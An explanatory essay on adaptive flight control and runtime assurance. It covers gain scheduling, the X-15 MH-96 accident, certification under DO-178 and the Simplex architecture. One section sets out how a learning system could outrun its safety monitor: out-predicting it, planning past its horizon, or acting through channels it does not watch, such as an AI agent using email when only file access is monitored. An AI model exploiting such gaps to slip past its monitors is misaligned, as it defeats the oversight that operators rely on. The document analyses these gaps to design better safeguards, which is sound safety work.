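# Fixed safety envelopes and learning systems more capable than their monitors

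## Adaptive controllers, safety envelopes and monitors

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during operation in response to what it measures. Aircraft designers have wanted such controllers since the 1950s, because an aircraft that retunes itself can fly well over a wider range of speeds and altitudes, and might survive damage that nobody planned for. But nobody can say before take-off exactly what the controller's settings will be an hour later. One response is to let the controller learn but limit what it may do with the aircraft. Engineers define a safety envelope, the set of states that the aircraft must stay within, and add a safety monitor, a simple component that checks at run time whether the aircraft is about to leave the envelope.

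The safety envelope stays as its designers set it, while the system inside it, here called the learner, may keep improving. The learner may be an adaptive controller, a neural network or an AI agent. If it comes to predict its surroundings better than the designers do, it is no longer obvious that the envelope protects anyone.

### Feedback and gain

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target value, and acts on the difference. *What Is Gain Scheduling?* (Douglas, 2018), a tutorial for the software firm MathWorks, uses the pitch autopilot of a commercial aircraft as the example. If the target is a nose-up angle of 10 degrees, the controller subtracts the current angle from 10 and multiplies the difference, called the error, by a number called the gain. With a gain of 3 and an error of 5 degrees, the output is 15. That output drives the elevator, the hinged surface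 at the tail that pitches the aircraft. As the nose comes up, the error shrinks, and so does the output. Many controllers have three gains, for the error, its running total and its rate of change, but one is enough to show the problem.

In a crude model, the aircraft pitches at a rate proportional to the elevator command, $\dot\theta = b\,u$, and the controller sets $u = K e$, where $e$ is the pitch error, $K$ is the gain and $b$ is the effectiveness of the elevator. For a constant target the error obeys $\dot e = -bK e$, so it dies away at a rate equal to the product $bK$. In practice, sensors, computers and hydraulics add a delay of $\tau$ seconds between measurement and response. The error still dies away as long as $bK\tau$ stays below $\pi/2$, about 1.57. Above that, each correction arrives so late that it makes the next swing larger.

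With $b = 0.5$ per second, $K = 2$ and a delay of half a second, the product is 0.5 and the nose settles after a slight overshoot. But the force on a deflected elevator grows roughly with the square of airspeed. If the aircraft doubles its speed, $b$ rises fourfold in this model and the product rises to 2. The same controller then drives the aircraft into growing oscillations, even though nothing in it is broken.

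### Gain scheduling

The obvious remedy is to cut $K$ to 0.5 when the aircraft is fast, which is called gain scheduling. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, a NASA survey by Jacklin (2008), describes the procedure. Engineers design an ordinary controller, then compute and store a set of gains for each of a finite number of flight conditions. In flight, the computer reads the aircraft's airspeed, altitude and configuration and looks up the matching set. At any one flight condition the controller is a conventional fixed one, so engineers can test each set, in simulation and in the air, at the condition they chose it for. *Gain Scheduling*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström from Lund University, shows a pitch channel whose gains depend on airspeed and height.

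Schedules have their own problems. In Douglas's example, the gain is 3 at Mach 0.5 and above, and 2 below it. (The numbers are illustrative; real elevators usually need less gain at high speed.) If the aircraft slows through Mach 0.5 with 5 degrees of error left, the output drops from 15 to 10 in a single time step and the elevator jerks. Designers avoid this by interpolating between stored values, but the tuning guarantees performance only at the stored points, so they have to check the conditions in between by simulation. The tables also grow quickly. Four scheduling variables with five bands each require 625 sets of gains.

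Whether this counts as adaptive control is partly a matter of taste. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011), a standard textbook, calls it "open-loop" adaptation because the gains change with conditions but nothing measures whether the change helped. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by Honeywell and NASA for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), excludes it because the table holds only values that engineers worked out beforehand. The stricter usage is more helpful for safety because it separates controllers whose settings are all tested in advance from those whose settings are not.

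A schedule also depends on a fixed relation between the quantities it reads and the way the aircraft responds, and Landau and colleagues warn that the scheme can fail if that relation changes. If an aircraft loses half its elevator in flight, $b$ falls by roughly half, but at the same speed and altitude the table still returns the gain for an intact aircraft. Jacklin sees no way to extend the table to such cases, because the possible kinds and degrees of damage are endless.

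### Controllers that work out their gains in flight

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea of adaptation in engineering to a 1957 paper by Drenick and Shahbender, who defined an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters toward better performance. The motive came from autopilots, because high-performance aircraft flew in such a wide range of conditions that an autopilot with constant gains might confine them to a small part of that range.

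The usual design has two loops, one around the other. The inner loop is the ordinary feedback controller, which corrects the pitch, and the outer loop adjusts that controller. In one common version, a reference model, which is a small calculation running alongside the aircraft, gives the response a well-tuned aircraft would show to the same command, and the outer loop changes the gain until the real response matches. In the crude model above, suppose the error in the reference response dies away at a rate of 1 per second, as it does with $b = 0.5$ and $K = 2$. If the aircraft loses half its elevator, $b$ falls to 0.25 and the error dies away at only 0.5 per second. The outer loop detects the gap and raises $K$ towards 4, where $bK$ is 1 again, even though no sensor has reported any damage.

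The earliest recipe for the adjustment, which Whitaker and colleagues published in 1958 and which engineers call the MIT rule, is short enough to write down:

$$\dot K = -k\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial \varepsilon}{\partial K}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the actual and the reference response, and $k$ sets the speed of adaptation. The rule moves the gain in the direction that shrinks the squared gap. It can also become unstable, as Annaswamy and Fradkov recount, especially when there is enough lag between measuring the gap and adjusting the gain. Researchers spent the 1960s and 1970s deriving rules with proofs of stability. In the early 1980s they found that those rules could also fail under outside disturbances or dynamics that the designers had left out of their equations, and they made further repairs.

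In adaptive control, people fix the controller's structure in advance. The field's fundamental hypothesis, according to Landau and colleagues, is that for any possible values of the plant's parameters, a controller with that structure can do the job if its own parameters have the right values. Adaptation only searches for those values, so an adaptive autopilot is much more limited than the word "learning" now suggests.

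The other feature is that an adaptive system's behavior depends on its history. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that engineers can predict such a system's performance only if they know what it has already learned from. Two aircraft of the same type, at the same speed and height, may have different controller gains because one of them flew through rough air ten minutes earlier. The 1967 loss of an X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive controller was a concrete example of this concern.

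### Frozen systems and systems that learn in service

Much of what people call machine learning in aviation does not learn during flight. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a fuel gauge developed by Goodrich and Barron Associates. The shape of the tanks and the behaviour of the sensors ruled out a simple formula, so the conventional gauge needed a very large lookup table. The developers instead trained a small neural network on data from a detailed simulation of the fuel system. They checked the network against separate data and showed mathematically that its output could not vary wildly between the test points. They then made it a frozen system, which is one that was trained on data but no longer changes once in service. In operation, it raised much the same safety concerns as a conventional gauge.

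Regulators make the same distinction in different terms. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the terms "offline" and "online" learning in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The FAA avoided those terms because it was concerned that readers would take "online" to mean connected to the internet.

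Freezing a learning system prevents its behaviour from changing in service, but does not limit how capable it is when it enters service. A frozen network may already predict the airflow over a wing better than any equation in its monitor, and the next version, trained on more data, may do so by a wider margin.

### What the airframe can do and what the monitor permits

A safety envelope is easy to confuse with a flight envelope, which is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads, in combination, that the airframe can fly without stalling or breaking. People choose the safety envelope. They normally make it smaller than the flight envelope, and they can include limits unrelated to aerodynamics. For example, an airframe might tolerate a bank of 60 degrees where the safety envelope stops at 30, and the safety envelope might also exclude flyable airspace over a city.

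The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. An aircraft sinking at 50 metres per second that can pull up at 5 metres per second squared needs 250 metres to stop its descent ($v^2/2a$). At 200 metres above the ground, it can no longer avoid hitting the ground, although it has not yet crossed any height limit. Engineers therefore use the designers' model of the aircraft and its surroundings to work out when the monitor must hand control to a simple, verified backup controller. They call this arrangement runtime assurance.

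Limits can also apply to the parameters a learning system estimates. For adaptive schemes that only improve efficiency, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest a safe range for each parameter. If an estimate leaves its range, a monitor replaces it with a fixed value such as the midpoint, and engineers must show beforehand that the sudden change does no harm. But when the estimate feeds the flight controls, an error can make the aircraft less robust even if the estimate stays within its tolerance. The researchers also doubt that engineers can always set such bounds or provide a fallback for controllers that adjust their gains directly.

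### How competence can outgrow a monitor

"More capable than its monitor" can mean at least three things, and arguments about safety envelopes often slide from one to another.

The learner may predict its surroundings better than its monitor does. If ice builds up on the wing, for example, an adaptive controller might pick up the changed response within a minute, while the monitor's trigger point still comes from the designers' model of a clean wing. The monitor may then step in too late, or when nothing is wrong. The advantage of better prediction is limited, however. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that predictive ability "does not translate directly into the ability to control", and an accurate forecast of a stall does not help an aircraft that lacks the elevator authority to prevent it.

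The learner may plan further ahead than its monitor. Suppose a monitor checks speed, bank and terrain for the next ten seconds as an aircraft flies up a narrowing valley. Every ten-second stretch passes the check until the valley is too tight for a turn and its end too high to climb over. A learner that optimises over ten minutes can reach that point through permitted steps if the route scores well on the measure its designers gave it. It can equally well avoid the valley, since long planning is dangerous only in combination with a bad objective or a gap in the limits. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error on a reward, most directly produces this ability because in harder cases an action affects all later rewards. EASA (2026) added the method to its draft guidance only in June of that year.

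The learner may also have means of acting that the monitor does not watch. If a controller pumps fuel towards the tail, a monitor that tracks only the elevator, airspeed and bank angle detects nothing unusual, but the shift in weight can leave the aircraft barely stable. Control engineers use the related concept of observability. If the measurements don't reflect some part of a system's state, no component that relies on them can respond to that part. EASA uses the term "novelty" for a similar gap in the description of a system's operating conditions, where data fall within every listed limit but would have fallen outside if the designers had listed one more parameter. An AI agent might act through an email account while its monitor checks only file access.

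A learner can be ahead of its monitor in one of these respects and behind in the others. An adaptive pitch controller may predict the aircraft's response better than the designers' model does, but it doesn't plan ahead and controls only the elevator. A route planner may look hours ahead but use a cruder model of the aircraft than its monitor does. Depending on where the learner is ahead, the monitor may need a better model, a longer prediction horizon, or more sensors.

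There are roughly four views on what to do about this. The most cautious is that regulators should certify a system, that is, formally find that it meets the safety requirements for its use, only if its behaviour is fixed before flight. Defenders of runtime assurance reply that with a sound monitor and backup controller, engineers can bound the learner without needing to know how it works. Sceptics distrust any bound that people derived from a poorer model of the world than the learner's own. Others would keep the bound but loosen or tighten it as knowledge of the system and its surroundings grows.

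## The case for approving only behaviour that is fixed before flight

Regulators approve an aircraft using evidence that engineers gathered about one particular system before it entered service. This assumes, as Wilkinson and colleagues put it, that correct behaviour "can be specified, predicted, and verified prior to operation". A controller that learns in flight undermines each part of this assumption. Its designers cannot fully specify what it should do, because they want it to handle situations they cannot list. They cannot predict its gains without knowing its history, and the settings they verified before take-off may change during the flight.

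This argument holds even though most of the changes a controller makes by learning may well be improvements. The regulator tested the old settings, and those results do not show which later changes were improvements. If the system is frozen, the results still apply to the system in flight. For the same reason, Wilkinson and colleagues want developers of frozen systems to show that they have disabled the updating mechanism, so that the system cannot become adaptive by accident.

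An obvious objection is that the aircraft can change even when the controller does not. As with gain scheduling, damage can leave a fixed controller with settings that suited the intact aircraft. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that non-adaptive designs assume that the environment, including the sensors and actuators, stays constant. Regulators' best reply is that engineers can at least list the conditions they tested. A fixed controller can behave unexpectedly only when the aircraft or the weather falls outside those conditions. An adaptive one can also do so when the aircraft is intact and the weather ordinary, because it may have reached a combination of settings that nobody has tried.

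### How the MH-96 set its gain

The standard example is the X-15, a rocket aircraft that NASA flew between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet and exceed Mach 6. During a flight, the dynamic pressure, which determines how much force a deflected control surface produces, could rise from almost zero to a very high value within minutes. Two of the three X-15s had gains that the pilot selected. The third, the X-15-3, carried Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive controller.

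NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), a review of the whole flight programme, explains how the aircraft's MH-96 controller worked. A simple reference model turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of pitch or roll, and the controller multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rates by a gain. Raising the gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, until the aircraft began to oscillate. The MH-96 therefore raised its gain until a small oscillation appeared, then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation below a preset size. Engineers called the gain at which oscillation began the critical gain.

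Adjusting the gain in response to oscillation is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the aerodynamics. In the crude pitch model from the previous section, with elevator effectiveness $b = 0.5$ per second and a delay of half a second, oscillations start to grow when the gain $K$ passes about 6.3. If the air thins until $b$ is 0.05, the critical gain rises to about 63. The MH-96 could follow that change without measuring air density or $b$, because it responded only to the oscillation.

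Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the signal that drove the adjustment as

$$y = |G_f(s)\,\delta_{ad}| - k_{set}$$

Here $\delta_{ad}$ is the controller's output, $G_f$ is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear (around half a cycle per second in the reconstruction), and $k_{set}$ is the largest oscillation the designers would tolerate. The gain went down when $y$ was positive and up when it was negative.

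Designers of fixed controllers normally leave a gain margin, the factor by which the gain can rise before the system becomes unstable. The example above has a gain of 2 and a critical value of 6.3, so its margin is about 3. The MH-96 was designed to keep its margin near 1.

It was largely successful. The system flew 65 times, and NASA credited it with a nearly constant response across the aerodynamic flight conditions. When technicians coated one horizontal stabiliser with about half an inch of experimental heat-shield material, the handling did not change. During re-entry, the MH-96 damped out the aircraft's swinging earlier than the fixed-gain system on the other X-15s did. Dydek and colleagues note that pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as its sister aircraft.

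The weak part was the gain changer, which set the gain by the size of oscillations in one frequency band. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise all added to that signal, so the gain could drop even when the aircraft was nowhere near instability. On one flight, electrical noise degraded the system so badly that the pilot switched from automatic to manual thruster control.

The opposite error was more dangerous. A large command could push the electronics to their limit, where they no longer showed a small oscillation added to the command. The gain changer then detected no oscillation and raised the gain past its critical value. The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so a large pitch demand could leave no movement for roll control. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll as a result. On one of them, the pilot had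 commanded only modest pitch, together with some roll.

### The accident of 15 November 1967

According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the B-52 released Major Michael Adams in the X-15-3 at 10:30:07. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wing-tip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Within half a minute of the first arcing, Adams reported warning lights for the computer and instruments that supplied his flight data. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment because they did not class it as critical to flight.

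Adams then rocked the wings as planned, but he banked further than planned, and the aircraft began a slow yaw to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers. Fifteen seconds later the flight controller told him he was "looking real good". At 10:33:05 Adams switched to manual control of the thrusters. His main attitude display was in a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and his inputs suggest that he read it as if it were in the normal mode. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

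After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin and into a 45-degree inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of constant size. It drove the control surfaces back and forth between their limits at 26 degrees per second, the fastest they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

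NASA's accounts differ on how much the controller was to blame for this. In 1971 NASA wrote that the controller failed to damp the motions left over from the spin because saturation in one axis removed control in another, and that these motions continued until the loads exceeded what the structure could bear. Barshi and colleagues go further, concluding that the oscillating control surfaces themselves produced the destructive loads. They also think the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

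But the later analyses put more weight on the earlier problems. Barshi and colleagues name the untested experiment as the latent cause. The proximate cause, in their view, was that neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control alerted Adams to unreliable controls and data. They think the flight was very likely recoverable if the controllers had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, similarly stress the electrical and instrument failures that influenced the pilot's decisions. The original accident board had speculated that Adams was prone to a form of spatial disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this affected him during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres.

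Adaptation did not start the accident, though it probably caused the final stage. The accident is also a poor example of unforeseeable behaviour, because Barshi and colleagues list the MH-96's *known* tendency to oscillate at or close to maximum gain among the contributing factors. Engineers knew about the hazard and relied on a pilot to switch the system off, and the pilot forgot during an emergency. That is a reason not to certify such a design, but it is at least as good a reason to add an automatic cut-off.

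### Would a modern adaptive controller have recovered?

Dydek and colleagues tried to reproduce the accident in simulation. They built a nonlinear model of the X-15 from flight data, wind-tunnel measurements and theoretical calculations, and added their reconstruction of the MH-96. A conventional outer loop replaced the pilot and steered towards the planned speed and altitude. With no failures, the simulated aircraft stayed close to the plan, with altitude errors generally below 1% of the peak altitude.

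Eighty seconds into the run, the researchers cut the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80% to represent the electrical disturbance. The heading began to drift and hovered around 15 degrees. Near its peak altitude the aircraft left the planned path, then entered a spinning dive, and the adaptive gain system went into a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking during the planned manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin. The researchers attribute the failure to recover to piloting techniques that their outer loop lacked.

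This matches the order of events well but is weaker evidence about their cause. Dydek and colleagues had no flight recording of the accident and worked from the radio transcript. They attribute the drift in heading to the asymmetry of the failed surface. In the timeline of Barshi and colleagues, the drift began during the wing-rocking, and their list of causes includes no lasting loss of one tail surface. The real electrical disturbance also stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. The simulation shows that losing most of one surface would have been sufficient to defeat the MH-96, and Dydek and colleagues likewise describe their result as "sufficient conditions that may have led to the crash".

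They then replaced the MH-96 with their own design, which adds an adaptive correction to a baseline controller whose gains engineers compute in advance at ten points along the planned flight. The adaptive law limits the size of its parameters. It also subtracts the tracking error caused by a surface reaching its limit and adapts only to the rest, which removes one way saturation can distort the adaptation. With the same 80% loss, the new controller completed the manoeuvre with close to normal performance, although it held the surfaces at or near their limits for long periods.

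The researchers conclude from this that, with such controllers, every X-15 flight "without a single exception" would have been safe. The simulation cannot support so strong a claim. They tested the controller on the same kind of failure that their equations represent, a loss of effectiveness with a known limit on deflection. The simulation leaves out the sensors' own dynamics and has no erratic instruments, whereas Adams's instruments were unreliable for much of the flight. It also cannot represent a pilot who misreads a display. The new design has a better baseline controller and more measurements as well as a better adaptive law, so without a run of the new baseline alone, nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from adaptation.

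Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) returned to the subject in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, and more fairly described their work as an examination of "how and what if" scenarios. The work does show that the specific weakness of the MH-96 has a known remedy, but a regulator would still ask about failures the researchers did not model.

### What the software standard requires

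The main standard for airborne software is DO-178, from the American standards body RTCA. Version B dates from 1992 and version C from 2011. The standard describes the processes developers should use to specify, write and test software, and applies equally to all airborne software. Jacklin observes that the FAA also accepts other means of compliance but has not defined any, so people treat the guidance as a set of requirements.

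He sorts DO-178B into 25 topics and marks six of them as harder for adaptive software:

| Topic | Why adaptation makes it harder |
|---|---|
| Performance requirements | The usual stability margins assume that the gains are constant |
| Software requirements | Designers know only roughly what the controller should do, for instance after unknown damage |
| Verification plan | No accepted procedure shows that the learning reaches the right values in time |
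| Test cases and procedures | The right values may not be unique, or may not exist, so there is little to test against |
| Plan for certification | No approved adaptive controller exists to serve as a model |
| Life-cycle data | Engineers tune by trial and error and rarely record what failed |

The other 19 topics, including source code, configuration records and quality assurance, are no harder than for ordinary software, although the list of failure modes gets more complicated. The difficulties in the last two rows of the table result partly from those in the first four, and might ease once somebody has taken an adaptive controller through the process.

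Wilkinson and colleagues reduce the problem to two central difficulties. The first is that a gain is a real number, so it has infinitely many possible values even inside a narrow range, and engineers cannot show by review, test or conventional analysis that the software meets its requirements at every one of them. The second is that engineers often don't know what result a test should give, so they can't tell whether the software has passed. Suppose an adaptive controller may set its pitch gain anywhere between 1 and 4, and a tester feeds it an error of 5 degrees. The correct output could be anything from 5 to 20, depending on what the controller has learned, which the tester cannot observe.

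More simulation helps only up to a point. With ten uncertain quantities and five trial values for each, a full grid needs almost ten million runs and still leaves the values between grid points untested. Random sampling avoids the grid, but demonstrating the low failure rates that aviation demands takes even more runs. Jacklin cites a failure rate of less than one in a billion for a single system without a backup. To support that figure with 95% confidence by sampling alone, engineers would need about three billion representative runs without a failure.

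Redundancy is also harder to use with adaptive controllers. Designers of critical systems like to calculate the same answer in two different ways and compare the results. But Jacklin points out that two differently built adaptive controllers can reach the same final state by different routes, so a disagreement along the way need not mean that either has failed.

### Why good controllers stop learning and fast ones oscillate

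The most distinctive problems with testing an adaptive controller come from the learning process itself, and a small model is enough to show them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap between the actual and the reference response, and $\kappa$ the amount by which the gain differs from its correct value. Let $x$ be the signal that the gain multiplies, which can count as constant over a short period. A standard adaptive rule then gives

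$$\dot\varepsilon = -a\,\varepsilon + b\,x\,\kappa, \qquad \dot\kappa = -k\,x\,\varepsilon$$

where $a$ is the rate at which the gap would close by itself, $b$ is the effectiveness of the elevator and $k$ is the speed of adaptation.

If $x$ is zero, the second equation reduces to $\dot\kappa = 0$, so the gain stays the same even if it is wrong. In a pitch autopilot, $x$ is the pitch error. A good controller keeps this error close to zero, so it has almost nothing to learn from. To learn the right values, it needs persistent excitation, meaning inputs that keep the system moving enough to reveal how it responds.

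Noise makes this worse. Suppose a controller estimates $b$ by dividing the pitch rate by the elevator command, and the measured pitch rate can be off by up to 0.1 degrees per second either way. If the true value of $b$ is 0.5 and the command is 5 degrees, the estimate falls between 0.48 and 0.52. In smooth flight the command may be only 0.1 degrees, and the estimate can then fall anywhere between -0.5 and 1.5. A negative value would mean the elevator works backwards. Jacklin describes the same effect in real algorithms, which begin to fit measurement noise when they are near their best setting and can then diverge.

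Engineers can add a small wobble to the controls, which improves learning but makes the flight less steady. They can also switch learning off whenever the error is small. Jacklin notes that these fixes are easy to try in simulation but hard to verify analytically. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest a dead band, which blocks learning unless the aircraft is moving enough to provide useful data. This protects the existing estimate, but if something breaks after a long, calm cruise, that estimate may be hours old.

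The same two equations show what happens when designers turn up the speed of adaptation. Together they give

$$\ddot\varepsilon + a\,\dot\varepsilon + k\,b\,x^2\,\varepsilon = 0$$

which also describes a weight on a spring, with $k$ stiffening the spring and nothing adding to the friction. Take $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $x = 1$. With $k = 0.5$, the gap closes without oscillating. With $k = 50$, the peak gap is only about a quarter as large, but the response swings back and forth every 1.3 seconds and does not settle noticeably sooner. If the adaptation also acts on measurements that are half a second old, the slow version still settles, while the swings of the fast version grow.

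People most want adaptation when an aircraft is damaged, but a damaged aircraft may not stay in the air long enough for slow learning. According to Jacklin, high adaptation gains, which speed up learning, often lead to rapid oscillation, especially with noisy measurements, and engineers usually find the compromise between speed and stability by trial and error in a detailed simulation. This makes certification awkward, because engineers are expected to set out the tests and pass criteria in advance.

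A mathematical proof of stability does not remove the conflict. The usual approach, Lyapunov's method, is to find a quantity similar to energy that can never increase. In the model above, $V = \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac{b}{2k}\kappa^2$ is such a quantity, because its rate of change is $-a\varepsilon^2$. This holds for every positive value of $k$, so the proof covers the oscillating version as well as the smooth one. It also leaves out the delay, which makes the fast version unstable. Jacklin similarly objects that the proofs for real controllers do not guarantee how quickly the learning converges, and that they depend on a description of the aircraft that may no longer hold after damage. He also worries that certification officials may not trust a proof that only specialists can follow.

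Wilkinson and colleagues favour a method called L1 adaptive control, which separates the speed of adaptation from the robustness of the controller, so that the controller can adapt as fast as the hardware allows. They present its guarantees as a solution to the conflict between speed and robustness. But they also want engineers to write down the assumptions behind any stability proof, and monitors to check in flight that those assumptions still hold.

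### The developers' reply

Some developers never accepted that there was a gap. Jacklin cites a 2005 conference presentation by Santhanam for the view that developers can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B with the methods they already use for ordinary software.

The code that updates a gain is ordinary code. Given the same starting values and inputs, it produces the same outputs, and reviewers can read it, trace it to its requirements and test every branch. Only a number in memory changes in flight, and ordinary software also stores numbers that change. For example, a navigation computer's position estimate depends on the whole flight so far, but engineers still regard the computer's behaviour as specified.

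Jacklin grants that developers could write all the documents, but objects that DO-178B contains no measure of whether the documents are good enough. It leaves that judgement to the FAA and the engineering representative who works with it on the certification, and in 2008 neither had an approved adaptive controller to compare with. Testers can check the navigation computer's estimate against a true value outside the software, whereas the true value of a controller's gain after unknown damage may be unknown or not unique.

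Eight years later, Wilkinson and colleagues took a position between the two. They write that their methods fit within the existing regulatory framework and that "no major change need be contemplated", which is close to what the developers had said. But they also conclude that a process based mainly on testing probably cannot certify an adaptive system. DO-178 covers whether the code meets its requirements, on the assumption that those requirements are correct. For adaptive systems, most of the work therefore moves to an earlier stage, where engineers have to state the safety properties mathematically and prove them.

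The developers worked through the DO-178 objectives for one example controller, but ran out of resources before they could settle whether some of the objectives posed special difficulties. They also needed two techniques that did not yet exist, one to divide the learned settings into a manageable number of equivalent groups and another to measure how much of the range the tests had covered. They were probably right that the rules did not forbid adaptive control, but nobody yet had the evidence the rules required.

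### Where the authorities stand in late 2026

Official guidance still follows the division between "learned" and "learning" AI that the FAA drew in its 2024 roadmap. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers models that developers freeze before approval and excludes online learning. EASA added reinforcement learning in June 2026, but that does not by itself permit learning in flight, because developers can freeze a network trained that way like any other.

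SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have a joint committee working on ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aeronautical products that contain machine learning. The committee also started with fixed models, limiting the standard's first issue to models whose training ends before they enter service.

In practice, authorities already take the cautious position of approving only behaviour that is fixed before flight. Developers of frozen systems have increasingly detailed guidance to follow, but a developer who wants a flight-critical controller to keep learning in service has no comparable route and would have to negotiate one. The authorities began with frozen systems, where their existing methods still apply, so the lack of a route for learning controllers is not a finding that such controllers are unsafe.

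### Limits on what may adapt

In their FAA-sponsored study, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the safe use of adaptive systems requires constraints on the architecture and on the adaptation it permits, but they do not recommend a ban. Jacklin had reached a similar conclusion in 2008. He saw only two ways to deal with a controller that engineers cannot prove reliable in all conditions: narrow what it has to do, or install tools that check its performance during flight.

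Wilkinson and colleagues combine the two in their example, a flight controller that updates its parameters only when triggered, for example by a pilot command or a detected failure. Each learned value must stay within a range, as with efficiency parameters, but here engineers must show that the aircraft is stable and controllable throughout that range and that the control error shrinks almost to zero in use. Monitors check for loss of stability, excessive use of computing resources and violations of the assumptions behind the proofs. If one raises an alarm, recovery logic takes over, and a fader smooths the switch between conventional and adaptive control.

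This is close to runtime assurance, which ASTM's standard F3269 describes for aircraft functions that engineers cannot verify by conventional means. NASA has also flown an adaptive controller, with limited authority, on the Space Launch System rocket. The study's proposal keeps much of the cautious view because, before flight, engineers still specify, predict and verify the permitted range and the response to leaving it, though no longer each individual setting.

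No single range of gains that lets the system compensate for a damaged elevator at low speed is also safe at high speed. In the crude pitch model, an aircraft that loses half its elevator needs a gain of 4 to respond as it did before, so a useful range has to include 4. At twice the speed and with an intact elevator, $b$ is 2 per second, and a gain of 4 with a half-second delay puts the product $bK\tau$ at 4, far above the stability limit of 1.57. The limits therefore have to vary with the flight condition, and engineers have to calculate them from their own model of the aircraft.

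## The case that an envelope holds against any controller

Runtime assurance places no limits on learning and restricts only what the learner can do to the aircraft. Its defenders agree with the cautious view that nobody can verify the learner before flight. They conclude that engineers should verify the rest of the system and arrange it so that safety does not depend on the learner.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) state this claim in its strongest form in their tutorial, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. They write that a properly built mechanism keeps the whole system safe indefinitely, "regardless of the chosen primary controller", their term for the learner. If they are right, the system's safety doesn't depend on how well the learner predicts or plans.

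### Simplex

The computer scientist Lui Sha gave the idea its best-known form in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the design as a switch between a complex, high-performance control system and a simple, high-assurance one. The combination keeps the safety of the simple system and gains the features of the complex one. Sha and three co-authors had named this arrangement the Simplex architecture in 1998.

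*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list through an interface that does not let it add, delete or alter items. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

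The output is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that the same argument would apply if a human did the sorting. Checking a million items takes about a million comparisons, whether a student or a superhuman programmer wrote the sorter, so the checker doesn't need to improve as the sorter improves.

Flying is harder to check than sorting because engineers usually cannot tell whether a single elevator command is correct. Simplex therefore uses a weaker test. The monitor predicts the state the command would lead to, and rejects the command if the simple controller might be unable to stabilise the aircraft from there. It accepts all other commands, including wasteful and pointless ones.

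Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise. Neither controller learns in flight, so the 777 illustrates the layout but does not test it with a learning controller.

A Simplex design appeals to regulators because the parts they have to trust stay fixed. Hobbs and colleagues write that verifying safety does not get harder as the learner becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when the learner changes. The test results that matter are those for the monitor, switch and backup controller. Learning does not alter any of these, so the cautious view that learning makes old test results irrelevant does not apply to them.

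### The parts in the ASTM standard

The standards organisation ASTM International turned this layout into a standard for aircraft in 2017 and revised it four years later. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), which engineers cite as F3269-21, divides the system into five parts:

| Part | What it does | Do engineers have to assure it? |
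|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the task itself, such as flying a route. This is the learner | No |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data for validity and consistency, and passes on data that the other assured parts can use | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Watches the aircraft, the complex function or both, and selects which function has control | Yes |
| Switch | Passes the selected function's output to the aircraft | Yes |
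| Recovery function | Generates commands intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state. This is the backup controller | Yes |

The standard also distinguishes the predefined bounds, which correspond to the safety envelope, from an earlier trigger threshold at which the monitor acts. Any violation of the bounds counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system, even if the learner issued the bad command. Designers derive the threshold from the bounds and determine both in advance, though both may vary with conditions.

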